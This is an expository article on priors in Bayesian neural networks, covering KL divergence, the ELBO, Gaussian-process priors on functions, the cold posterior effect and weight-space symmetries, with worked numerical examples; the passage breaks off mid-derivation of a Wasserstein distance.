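# Function-Space Priors and KL Divergence in Bayesian Neural Networks

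## Bayesian neural networks and the two places to put a prior

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, and so one function from inputs to outputs. A Bayesian network instead averages the predictions of many settings, some more plausible than others given the data. The averaged prediction is uncertain where the settings disagree. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and its main attraction is that the model's uncertainty can show when an input is unlike anything in the training data.

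Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution that the modeller fixes before seeing the data. This prior is usually on the network's weights, but hardly anyone has beliefs about an individual weight in a large network. People do have beliefs about the function the network should learn, such as that it is smooth or repeats every twelve months. One line of research therefore moves the prior, and everything that depends on it, from the weights to the functions.

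### From weights to predictions

A network with weights w maps an input x to an output f(x; w). The architecture fixes f, and each choice of w gives one function. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, treats an architecture as a map from parameters to functions and points out two defects. The map is not one-to-one, because different weights can give the same function. It also misses nearly all functions, because d weights can produce at most a d-dimensional set within an infinite-dimensional function space.

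Besides the prior p(w), the Bayesian treatment needs a likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the observed outputs if the weights were w. For independent data points it is the product of the terms p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ; w)). With Gaussian noise on the outputs, its logarithm is the familiar squared error, up to sign, scale and a constant. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

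p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, or evidence: the likelihood averaged over all weights drawn from the prior. To predict the output y* at a new input x*, one averages again, this time over the posterior:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | f(x*; w)) p(w | D) dw

A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, can be worked through by hand. The prior is w ~ N(0, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The noise has variance 0.25, and the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1. Inverse variances add, so the posterior has inverse variance 1 + 1/0.25 = 5 and is N(0.8, 0.2). At x = 2, the prediction averaged over this posterior has mean 1.6 and variance 2² × 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05. Using only the best weight, 0.8, gives the same mean but a variance of 0.25. Averaging roughly doubles the standard deviation, from 0.5 to 1.02, because it includes the uncertainty about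 w.

For a real network, neither integral has a closed form, and there may be millions of weights. Sampling from the posterior is the hard part. Given those samples, one can approximate the prediction by running the network with each sampled set of weights and averaging the outputs.

The usual prior is an independent Gaussian on every weight. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, attribute this choice to computational convenience. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026), which models a copper prospect in the Altai, still uses independent Gaussians, with a standard deviation for each weight that shrinks as the layer's number of inputs grows. This resembles the random initialization of an ordinary network, but Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explains that an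 initializer only sets the starting point and doesn't constrain the weights afterwards, while a prior keeps pulling them towards itself during training.

### KL divergence and the ELBO

The standard measure of how far one distribution Q lies from another, P, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = average under Q of log(q/p)

where q and p are the two densities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P agree. It is infinite if Q gives probability to something P rules out. It is not symmetric, so the order of the letters matters. For Gaussians in k dimensions with means μ and covariance matrices Σ, Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive the closed form step by step. With Q in the first place it reads:

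KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ tr(Σ_P⁻¹ Σ_Q) + (μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀ Σ_P⁻¹ (μ_Q − μ_P) − k + log(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q) ]

In one dimension the trace is a ratio of variances and the determinants are the variances themselves. Take Q to be the posterior N(0.8, 0.2) from the example and P the prior N(0, 1). Then

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ 0.2 + 0.64 − 1 + log 5 ] = ½ × 1.449 = 0.725

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Of this, 0.32 comes from moving the mean and 0.405 from narrowing the spread. With the arguments swapped, the divergence is 2.795.

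If the weights are independent under both distributions, the total KL divergence is the sum of the divergences for the individual weights. A million weights, each with the same divergence as this one, would give a total of about 725,000 nats.

Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into an optimization. One picks a tractable family of distributions and adjusts the member Q to bring KL(Q‖posterior) as low as possible. That divergence contains the unknown p(D), but substituting Bayes' rule and taking the average under Q isolates it:

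log p(D) = { E_Q[log p(D | w)] − KL(Q‖P) } + KL(Q‖posterior)

The part in braces is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence from the prior. The left side does not depend on Q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Since that divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(D). In the one-weight example, log p(D) = −1.431, and three candidates for Q compare as follows.

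| Q | Expected log-likelihood | KL(Q‖P) | ELBO | KL(Q‖posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the prior itself | −4.226 | 0 | −4.226 | 2.795 |
| N(0.8, 0.05), too narrow | −0.406 | 1.343 | −1.749 | 0.318 |
| N(0.8, 0.2), the exact posterior | −0.706 | 0.725 | −1.431 | 0 |

The narrow candidate fits the observation best and still loses, because its divergence from the prior more than cancels the gain.

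Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues made this practical for neural networks in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), with a method they named Bayes by Backprop. Each weight gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which doubles the number of parameters. At every step the algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise ε, sets w = μ + σε, runs the network, and updates μ and σ using the gradient of the objective. They also tried learning the prior's variances by gradient descent, but results got worse. They attribute this to the prior having few parameters, which lets it adapt quickly to the poor weights found early in training and then keep the posterior near them.

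### Distributions over functions

A distribution over functions does not have a density in the way a distribution over weights does, because a function has infinitely many values. We can instead specify it by giving the joint distribution of the values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) for every finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Sun and colleagues rely on the Kolmogorov extension theorem, under which these joint distributions define a single distribution over functions if they meet two conditions. Reordering the inputs must only reorder the values, and integrating out the extra values from the distribution for a larger set of inputs must give the distribution for the smaller set.

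If all these joint distributions are Gaussian, the result is a Gaussian process (GP). Two ingredients determine it: a mean function m(x), which modellers often set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the values at x and x′. The kernel carries most of the modeller's assumptions. Kitagawa (2026), in *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series*, lists the common ones, among them the Gaussian or RBF kernel:

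k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the function at any one input, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which values stay related. Values two units apart have correlation 0.135 when ℓ = 1 and 0.80 when ℓ = 3, so a typical function changes direction over that distance in the first case and barely bends in the second. A periodic kernel replaces the squared distance with a term in cos(2π(x − x′)/p). Values separated by any multiple of the period p then have correlation exactly 1, so every sampled function repeats. Sums and products of kernels are also kernels, so a trend with a yearly cycle can be modeled by adding a kernel for the trend to a periodic kernel.

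The smoothness of the functions depends on how the kernel behaves at very short distances. With ℓ = 1, the exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), also called Matérn-1/2, gives a correlation of 0.905 at a distance of 0.1, against 0.995 for the RBF kernel. Despite this small difference, the exponential kernel produces functions that are continuous but jagged, while the RBF kernel produces functions that can be differentiated without limit. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that unlimited smoothness is far too strong a default. They placed noise-free data in one corner of a square and computed the remaining variance elsewhere. Under the RBF kernel it was essentially zero across a neighbouring region with no data, while under the rougher Matérn kernels it rose quickly, as one would want. A prior on functions can therefore be badly wrong too, but it has the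 advantage that one can see what it assumes.

Weights enter this picture through the pushforward: the distribution over functions that results from drawing weights at random and running the network with them. For f(x) = wx with w ~ N(0, 1), the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is xx′, so the pushforward is a GP with a linear kernel. At the inputs 1 and 2 its covariance matrix is

[ 1 2 ]
[ 2 4 ]

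with determinant 0. Every function drawn is a straight line through the origin, and f(2) is always twice f(1). The RBF kernel with τ = ℓ = 1 has ones on the diagonal and 0.607 off it, a determinant of 0.632, so f(1) leaves f(2) partly open. Its covariance matrix keeps full rank however many distinct inputs one adds, which makes the GP non-degenerate. The linear one is degenerate: a single number describes each function.

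The difference between the two priors shows after one observation. Given y = 1 at x = 1 with noise variance 0.25, a zero-mean GP predicts at x a mean of k(x, 1)/(k(1, 1) + 0.25) and a variance of k(x, x) − k(x, 1)²/(k(1, 1) + 0.25), excluding the noise on a new measurement. At x = 5, the linear kernel gives mean 4 and variance 5. The RBF kernel gives mean 0 and variance 1 to three decimals, the same as before the observation. Both predictions are correct under their priors, since the linear kernel extends a line indefinitely, while the RBF kernel's correlation with the observed point becomes negligible after a few length scales.

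For a network with hidden layers and nonlinear units, sampling from the pushforward is just as easy, but its density generally has no closed form.

### Where the prior goes, and what the divergence is for

A modeller can choose a prior p(w) over weights and accept whatever pushforward results, or choose a distribution P over functions directly, for instance a GP with a suitable kernel. Even with a prior on functions, Q usually remains a network with random weights, because that is what one can train. *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) writes the resulting objective as the ELBO with the same expected log-likelihood, but with the KL divergence taken from the pushforward of Q to P. For a non-degenerate GP prior, this divergence is usually infinite.

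Beliefs about a curve should not depend on the number of hidden units in the network used to fit it. Sun and colleagues fitted networks of several sizes to 20 points from the curve y = x³. With Bayes by Backprop, which puts its prior on weights, the predictions changed drastically with the size of the network. With a prior on functions, the larger networks gave similar predictions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior, because a larger network also makes the posterior over weights harder to fit, and Sun and colleagues attribute the changes to both the prior and this difficulty.

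KL(Q‖P) appears in both the ELBO and PAC-Bayes bounds. In the ELBO, it is a training penalty that keeps Q from moving too far from the prior P to fit the data. A PAC-Bayes bound is a high-probability upper limit on the average error of predictors drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the bound's complexity term, so a larger divergence gives a weaker guarantee about unseen data. The prior must be chosen independently of the training data, but any procedure can be used to choose Q. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that Q need not be derived from P by Bayes' rule.

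Both jobs concern functions rather than weights, because the fit to the data and the error on new data depend on w only through f(·; w). In the one-weight model, the KL divergence from prior to posterior is the same whether it is computed on the weight or on the function. The value at x = 2 has prior N(0, 4) and posterior N(1.6, 0.8), and the divergence between them is 0.725. The weight's prior and posterior have the same divergence, because f(2) determines w and an invertible change of variables doesn't change KL. In a deep network, many weight settings give the same function, so the divergence between distributions over weights can exceed the divergence between the corresponding distributions over functions.

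Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, warn against assuming that a quantity predicts generalization because penalizing it during training improves test performance. Their example is weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. If Q and P are Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction, centred at the trained weights ŵ and at zero, then KL(Q‖P) is exactly ‖ŵ‖²/(2σ²), so weight decay is a KL penalty. It often improves test performance. But in many networks, rescaling the layers against each other can change ‖ŵ‖² substantially without changing any predictions, so ‖ŵ‖² alone is an unreliable measure of how well a trained network will generalize.

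The two uses of the divergence also differ in how accurate the estimate must be. If the estimate is half the true value, the training penalty is too weak, but a practitioner can double its coefficient. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the same estimate makes the bound too low, and the network's true error may lie above it.

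## Finding out what a prior on weights says about functions

A prior predictive check shows what a weight prior implies about functions by sampling from its pushforward, which requires no data or training. One draws a set of weights from the prior, plots the network's output over a range of inputs, and repeats this many times, then compares the plots with what one believes about the problem. If the targets are house prices scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and typical draws swing between −50 and 50, the prior is wrong, even if it looked reasonable as a distribution on weights.

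For a classifier, the natural choice is to plot the class probabilities, which the network computes by applying the softmax function to its raw outputs, the logits. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, ran this check on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, with an N(0, 1) prior on every weight. They used the training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. A typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every image, but the average over 100 draws was close to uniform because different draws favoured different classes. The check must therefore include individual draws, since the average looks reasonable even though hardly any of the sampled functions do.

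### Width, activation and depth

A network with one hidden layer of h units shows where such behaviour comes from:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼx + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to h

Here φ is the activation function. Let all the weights be independent with mean zero, with variance 1 for u and b and variance σᵥ² for v. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

Var f(x) = h σᵥ² E[φ(z)²], where z ~ N(0, x² + 1)

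For the ReLU activation, φ(z) = max(0, z), the expectation is (x² + 1)/2. At x = 1 it equals 1, so the variance of the output is hσᵥ². With σᵥ² = 1, the standard deviation of f(1) is 3.2 for 10 hidden units, 10 for 100 and 100 for 10,000. The same N(0, 1) prior therefore implies a different belief about the function at each width. Setting σᵥ² = 1/h keeps the standard deviation of f(1) at 1 for every width. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, gives this scaling as the usual assumption behind the infinite-width limit, in which the pushforward becomes a GP.

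The activation determines how the prior uncertainty changes away from the origin. With the 1/h scaling, the prior standard deviation of the ReLU network's output rises from 1 at x = 1 to 7.1 at x = 10, and it keeps growing roughly in proportion to x. For tanh, it rises only from 0.72 to 0.96 over the same range, because a tanh unit never outputs more than 1 in absolute value. Even with the same prior on the weights, the choice of activation should therefore depend on whether one expects the target to level off or keep growing outside the data.

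Depth compounds the effect of width. In a ReLU network without biases, each further hidden layer of width h multiplies the output variance by hσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of that layer's weights. For h = 100 and σ² = 1, the factor is 50. For σ² = 1/h, the factor is ½, so eight further layers shrink the standard deviation by a factor of 16. He scaling, σ² = 2/h, keeps the variance constant from layer to layer.

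Even then, depth changes the shape of the functions. Take two inputs whose correlation is ρ at one layer of a wide ReLU network without biases. At the next layer it is

[ √(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) ] / π

For two inputs at right angles, ρ starts at 0, and the correlation between their outputs rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.68 after four and 0.83 after eight. The weight variance does not appear in the formula, so rescaling the prior cannot stop the outputs for distinct inputs from becoming more similar with depth. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) show a similar flattening in tanh networks in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*. They drew functions from networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers under Gaussian priors, dividing each layer's sum by the square root of its number of inputs, and the deeper networks tended to produce horizontal lines.

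The outputs also stop being Gaussian. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) describes how independent Gaussian weights produce outputs with heavier tails as depth increases. This can be measured by the kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian. For a ReLU network without biases, with L hidden layers of h units, the kurtosis is 3(1 + 5/h)ᴸ. With eight layers, it is 4.4 if each layer has 100 units and 77 if each has 10. In the narrower network, most draws are nearly flat and a few are very large, even if the variance is exactly what the modeller wanted.

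### Faults of the independent Gaussian

By 2021 these observations had become a common complaint. Tran and colleagues objected that the weight prior has an uncontrolled effect on the functions. Fortuin added that a standard Gaussian is not "uninformative" in high dimensions, because its mass lies in a thin spherical shell. With a million weights, the length of the weight vector has a mean of about 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density is highest at the zero vector, where the network's output is constant, but in practice no draw comes near it.

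Trained networks don't look like draws from this prior either. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without a prior. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated.

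Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) make the same complaint in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, noting that the number of weights obscures how their distribution relates to the data. Their prior gives the weights entering each hidden unit a shared total variance and divides it among them at random. When the concentration parameter is small, a few weights get most of the variance, so the prior favours sparse networks. They report competitive predictions with substantially fewer effective parameters. The prior expresses a more meaningful belief than "every weight is N(0, 1)" because it concerns how many inputs a unit uses, but it still doesn't specify how smooth the function is.

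### The cold posterior effect

The most discussed evidence against the Gaussian prior comes from performance after training. Wenzel and colleagues raised the posterior to a power set by a temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the usual Bayesian posterior, and a lower T concentrates the distribution around its peak. In the one-weight model, whose posterior is N(0.8, 0.2), T = 0.1 gives N(0.8, 0.02). The prediction at x = 2 still has mean 1.6, but its variance falls from 1.05 to 0.33. Cooling to T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every observation ten times and narrowing the prior. If the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact, cooling should make predictions worse on average.

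Lowering the temperature T below 1 improved the predictions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and test loss improved significantly once T was below 1/10, and even T = 0.0001 beat both T = 1 and a single network trained by SGD. For a network that classifies film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect.

They also found signs of it in earlier work on variational inference, where researchers had multiplied the KL term of the ELBO by a factor λ below 1, in one case as low as 0.00001. This is related to cooling but differs from it, because it strengthens the likelihood and leaves the prior unchanged. With λ = 0.1, the best Q in the one-weight model is N(0.976, 0.024). Cooling only narrows the posterior, while weakening the KL term also moves the mean towards the data.

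The cause of the effect is still disputed. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, partly because of their prior predictive check and partly because the effect grew stronger in deeper and wider networks. No choice of variance for the Gaussian prior removed it. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues then tried priors of other shapes. In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors improved accuracy and removed or even reversed the effect. In ResNets, spatially correlated priors also improved performance but slightly increased the effect. A bad prior is therefore a good explanation for the effect in fully connected networks but a doubtful one in ResNets. *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Schnaus, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that priors learned from an earlier task also reduce the effect.

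Another possible cause is data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. The copies are not independent observations, so the product of their likelihood terms is no longer the probability of the data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, pointed to an experiment in the appendix of Wenzel and colleagues' own paper. In that experiment, the ResNet was trained without augmentation and with a replacement for batch normalization, a layer that makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, and T = 1 was close to optimal. Wenzel and colleagues had taken the experiment as slightly inconclusive evidence that the effect remains. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, could reproduce the effect with augmentation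 alone, with the prior alone, and with the curation of the dataset alone. The effect therefore seems unlikely to have a single cause.

Approximate inference can also produce the effect, even when the prior and likelihood are correct. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with variational posteriors that treat all weights as independent, as Bayes by Backprop does. The one-weight model shows the mechanism if w is replaced by (w₁ + … + w_P)/√P, with an N(0, 1) prior on each of the P weights. The slope still has prior N(0, 1) and exact posterior N(0.8, 0.2), but the best Q with independent weights gives it a variance of 1/(1 + 4/P). That is 0.33 for two weights and 0.96 for a hundred, close to the prior variance of 1. With a hundred weights, a temperature of 0.21 would bring the variance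 back to about 0.2.

Q underestimates the variance in directions the data do not constrain. With two weights, the exact posterior variance of (w₁ − w₂)/√2 is 1, and Q again gives 0.33. Odgers and colleagues prove that for linear regression with a spherical Gaussian prior, Q's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact one. This result cannot explain the original experiments, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use such a Q but sampled with a gradient-based Markov chain method, which agreed closely with a more exact sampler in small networks. The result does explain why variational methods might need cooling whatever the prior.

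Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the prior and the inference method directly. They tested four priors on the weights (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) with seven inference methods at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The data were CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They ran each configuration with three random seeds and left out augmentation. For a given dataset and method, the accuracy curves of the four priors largely overlapped. The methods differed much more:

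| Inference method | How it represents the posterior | Effect of temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | An independent Gaussian for each weight | Pronounced cold posterior effect |
| Linearized Laplace | A Gaussian around the trained weights, based on local curvature | Varies |
| SVGD, WGD | Several networks that repel each other in weight space | Weak |
| F-SVGD, F-WGD | Several networks that repel each other through their outputs | Slight, but clearer than in weight space |

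The two methods in the first row also had the weakest results overall, even at their best temperatures. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin advise practitioners to choose the inference method and tune the temperature before spending effort on simple families of priors. They did not test priors on functions, and they held the settings of each prior fixed, so the result doesn't show that priors are unimportant. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues saw large differences between priors when they sampled from the posterior, but only small ones when they used variational inference. A crude approximation may hide what the prior contributes. In that case, test scores are weak evidence of whether the prior was sensible, and a prior predictive check is more useful.

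Cooling also helps outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures in Bayesian deep Q-learning, where an agent learns from rewards in small video games. Performance, averaged over 50 random seeds, was clearly higher at lower temperatures.

### Many weights, one function

Judging a prior by its density, without drawing samples, is unreliable because very different weights can produce exactly the same function. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable because no amount of data could distinguish them.

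In the one-hidden-layer network above, exchanging two hidden units along with all their weights only reorders a sum. With h units there are h! orderings. If the activation is tanh, there is also a sign symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of uⱼ, bⱼ and vⱼ together leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, and one can do this separately for each unit. A generic setting of the weights therefore belongs to a set of

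2ʰ × h!

equivalent settings. That is 8 for two units, 3.7 billion for ten and about 10¹⁸⁸ for a hundred. An independent Gaussian prior with the same variance for all units gives every one of these settings the same density, so each peak of the exact posterior has that many copies. A Q with a single peak covers one of them. This need not harm its predictions, because the other copies make the same ones.

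ReLU units have a continuous scaling symmetry instead of the sign flip. Multiplying uⱼ and bⱼ by any c > 0 and dividing vⱼ by c leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). For a unit without a bias, the weights u = 1, v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same function. Under an N(0, 1) prior on each weight, the first pair has a density about 2 × 10²¹ times higher than the second, although this ratio does not reflect any difference between functions.

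The slope on the side where the unit is active, |u|v, is what matters for the function. Under the same prior, this slope lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 22%, compared with 8% for an N(0, 1) variable, and exceeds 3 in absolute value with probability 2%, compared with 0.3%. Gaussian priors on the two weights therefore give the slope a sharply peaked, heavy-tailed prior. This is hard to guess from the weight density, but a histogram of sampled slopes shows it clearly.

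Different weight priors can also give exactly the same prior on functions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, prove that in a ReLU network without biases, the standard deviations of the layers' priors affect only the scale of the output, through their product. Standard deviations of 0.1, 10 and 1 in three successive layers therefore give the same distribution over functions as 1, 1 and 1, because both products are 1.

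The symmetries also limit what one can learn from trained weights. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues found no correlations between the channels of a convolutional layer, but they note that their method could not have detected structured correlations, because training may put the channels in any order.

### Whether the architecture makes up for a vague prior

Wilson and Izmailov draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same facts. They hold that a prior over parameters "in isolation, has no meaning", so the vagueness of N(0, α²) is not an objection to using it. The architecture, they say, turns this prior into a structured prior on functions. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) makes the same point about convolutional networks, whose structure already reflects the properties of images.

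Wilson and Izmailov cite an earlier experiment in which a simple Gaussian kernel classifier reached 54% accuracy on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, and 71% when the images first went through a convolutional network with random, untrained weights. They also sampled weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, from priors at three scales, and measured how strongly its outputs for pairs of handwritten digits were correlated. At each scale, pairs showing the same digit had higher correlations than pairs showing different digits, even though the network had not been trained on any labels.

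Wilson and Izmailov attribute the lopsided draws that Wenzel and colleagues found to the scale of the logits. Softmax saturates quickly as that scale grows. With two classes and independent logits of standard deviation 10, one class gets more than 99% of the probability in 75% of draws, compared with 0.1% when the standard deviation is 1. They reproduced the lopsided draws with a weight variance of 10, then removed them by reducing the variance. They add that even under the badly scaled prior, the posterior corrected the scale quickly as data came in.

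This answers part of the objection. A smaller scale makes each draw less confident, but it does not make the draw distinguish better between images. In Wilson and Izmailov's own measurements on CIFAR-10, the outputs of a similar ResNet for different images had an average correlation of about 0.9 under the N(0, 1) prior. If the logits of two classes are independent of each other and Gaussian, and each has that correlation between images, a single draw ranks the same class first for 86% of image pairs, whatever the scale. Someone who knows that CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes would expect more variety. The data can correct this too, but few people would have chosen a prior with this feature. Rescaling also did not remove the cold posterior effect in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, although data augmentation may be the reason.

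The argument is also strongest for images, where decades of work have gone into the architecture. When a fully connected network is fitted to a time series or a table of measurements, its architecture gives the prior much less structure. It was in fully connected networks that Fortuin, Ober and colleagues could remove the cold posterior effect by changing the weight prior. No standard architecture encodes that a quantity repeats every twelve months or varies over a distance of two kilometres.

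Wilson and Izmailov accept that weight priors can be improved and call priors defined directly on functions a promising direction. But they warn against forcing a network to imitate a GP with a generic RBF kernel, because that could discard the structure that made the network worth using. Tran and colleagues, who match networks to GPs, concede that no theory shows a GP to be the better prior. They prefer it because its assumptions are easy to interpret and because it worked well in their experiments.

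## Writing a prior on functions

To set a prior on functions, a modeller can choose a GP by its kernel, use the GP that a very wide network converges to, adjust a weight prior until its functions resemble those of a chosen GP, or draw functions from a simulator. We can compare these methods on one example, in which the modeller believes that a quantity repeats every twelve months but doesn't know the shape of the cycle.

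### Choosing a kernel

With time in months, a periodic kernel for this belief is

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−[1 − cos(2π(x − x′)/12)] / ℓ²)

The modeller sets the period, the variance τ², and ℓ, which controls how sharply the curve can bend within a year. To let the cycle drift slowly over the years, the modeller can multiply this kernel by an RBF kernel with a long length scale, here 60 months. The table compares the function's predicted mean and standard deviation under these two kernels and under a plain RBF kernel with a length scale of 3 months. Each prior has variance 1, the periodic kernel has ℓ = 1, and the only observation is y = 1 at month 0, with noise variance 0.25.

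| Kernel | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.11 ± 0.99 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |
| Periodic | 0.11 ± 0.99 | 0.80 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.45 |
| Periodic × RBF | 0.11 ± 0.99 | 0.78 ± 0.48 | 0.11 ± 0.99 |

The observation is useless a year later under the RBF kernel, but equally informative on every anniversary under the periodic kernel. The product of the two kernels lies between these extremes, which is probably closer to what most people mean by a yearly cycle.

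A strong belief like this must also be accurate. If the modeller sets the period to 12.5 months by mistake, the prior correlation between values one year apart is still 0.97, so the error is hard to notice in a short series. For values ten years apart, the correlation falls to 0.16, although the true cycle is back at the same point.

GP users usually choose τ and ℓ by maximizing the marginal likelihood. Tran and colleagues avoid this because it adds computation. They give both parameters log-normal distributions, and sample a function by first drawing τ and ℓ, then drawing from the GP with those values. The resulting prior can represent uncertainty about how smooth the function is, but it is a mixture of GPs and no longer a GP itself.

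Most of the computation in a GP is linear algebra. Sampling a function at n inputs takes about n³/3 operations, or 3 × 10⁸ for a thousand inputs and 3 × 10¹⁴ for a hundred thousand.

### The Gaussian process of a very wide network

A network's architecture can also supply the kernel. Take the earlier network with one hidden layer of h units and add an output bias c:

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼx + bⱼ)

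All the weights are independent with mean zero. The bias c has variance σ_c², and each vⱼ has variance σᵥ²/h. To find the covariance, multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average. As in the earlier variance calculation, the products of different units average to zero. Each of the h remaining terms contributes (σᵥ²/h) E[φ(z)φ(z′)], where z = ux + b and z′ = ux′ + b share the same random u and b. The sum is

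k(x, x′) = σ_c² + σᵥ² E[φ(z)φ(z′)]

The width cancels, so this covariance is correct for any h, but the Gaussian shape requires a wide network. Apart from the bias, f is a sum of h independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as h grows (if c is Gaussian too). *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2024) credits this result to Radford Neal and Christopher Williams, who published it in 1996. Lee and colleagues (2017) and Matthews and colleagues (2018) extended it to deep networks. For one hidden ReLU layer without biases, the earlier formula gives a kurtosis of 4.5 for 10 units and 3.015 for 1,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

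The modeller specifies only the architecture, activation and variances, as for an ordinary weight prior. If the expectation has no closed form, the modeller can estimate it by averaging over random draws of u and b. Inference then takes as much computation as with any other GP.

Such a kernel does not express the yearly cycle by default. In a wide ReLU network with time in years, unit variances for u and b, and no output bias, the correlation between the function's values at times 0 and 0.5 is 0.90, and between times 0 and 1 it is 0.76. Under the periodic belief, the correlation between times 0 and 1 should be 1, and the correlation between times 0 and 0.5 should be lower.

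A periodic activation doesn't solve this. Take φ(z) = cos z + sin z with u ~ N(0, σ²), a symmetric distribution for b and σᵥ = 1. The expectation works out to

k(x, x′) = exp(−σ²(x − x′)²/2)

apart from the constant σ_c². This is an RBF kernel with length scale 1/σ. Each hidden unit repeats, but with its own random period 2π/|u|, and a sum of many such units does not repeat.

Replacing the input x, measured in months, with the pair cos(2πx/12) and sin(2πx/12) makes every function the network computes exactly periodic, at any width. In the wide ReLU limit with unit variances, the correlation between function values is 0.61 when they are three months apart, 0.32 at six months and 1 at twelve.

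Finding an activation that produces a desired kernel is much harder, and researchers have closed-form answers for only a few kernels. Meronen and colleagues found an activation for the Matérn family in 2020. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, tested this activation on a classification problem with two inputs. They measured the Wasserstein distance, explained below, between the predictions of the trained Bayesian network and those of the GP it should imitate. The distance was 21 when the weight variances were scaled by the width of the layer, and 42 when every weight had a variance of 1. An ordinary tanh network with scaled variances reached 25, so in this test the scale of the weights mattered more than having the right activation.

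### Fitting a weight prior to a chosen GP

We can also keep both the network and the GP. We give the weight prior adjustable settings ψ, such as one variance per layer, and optimize them until the pushforward resembles the GP at a set of inputs called measurement points.

A network that is far too small shows the limits of this approach. Let f(x) = wx with w ~ N(0, s²), and measure time in years. Under the periodic belief, f(1) = f(2) and both have variance 1, but every function the network can compute has f(2) = 2f(1). The two distributions share only the zero function, so the KL divergence between them is infinite for every s, and an optimizer cannot use it to choose s.

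The Wasserstein distance stays finite. It pairs each draw from one distribution with a draw from the other, choosing the pairing that makes the average distance smallest. The 2-Wasserstein version averages the squared distance. Here the best pairing uses the same standard Gaussian number ξ for both, so the network's values (sξ, 2sξ) are matched with (ξ, ξ). The average squared distance is

(s − 1)² + (2s − 1)²

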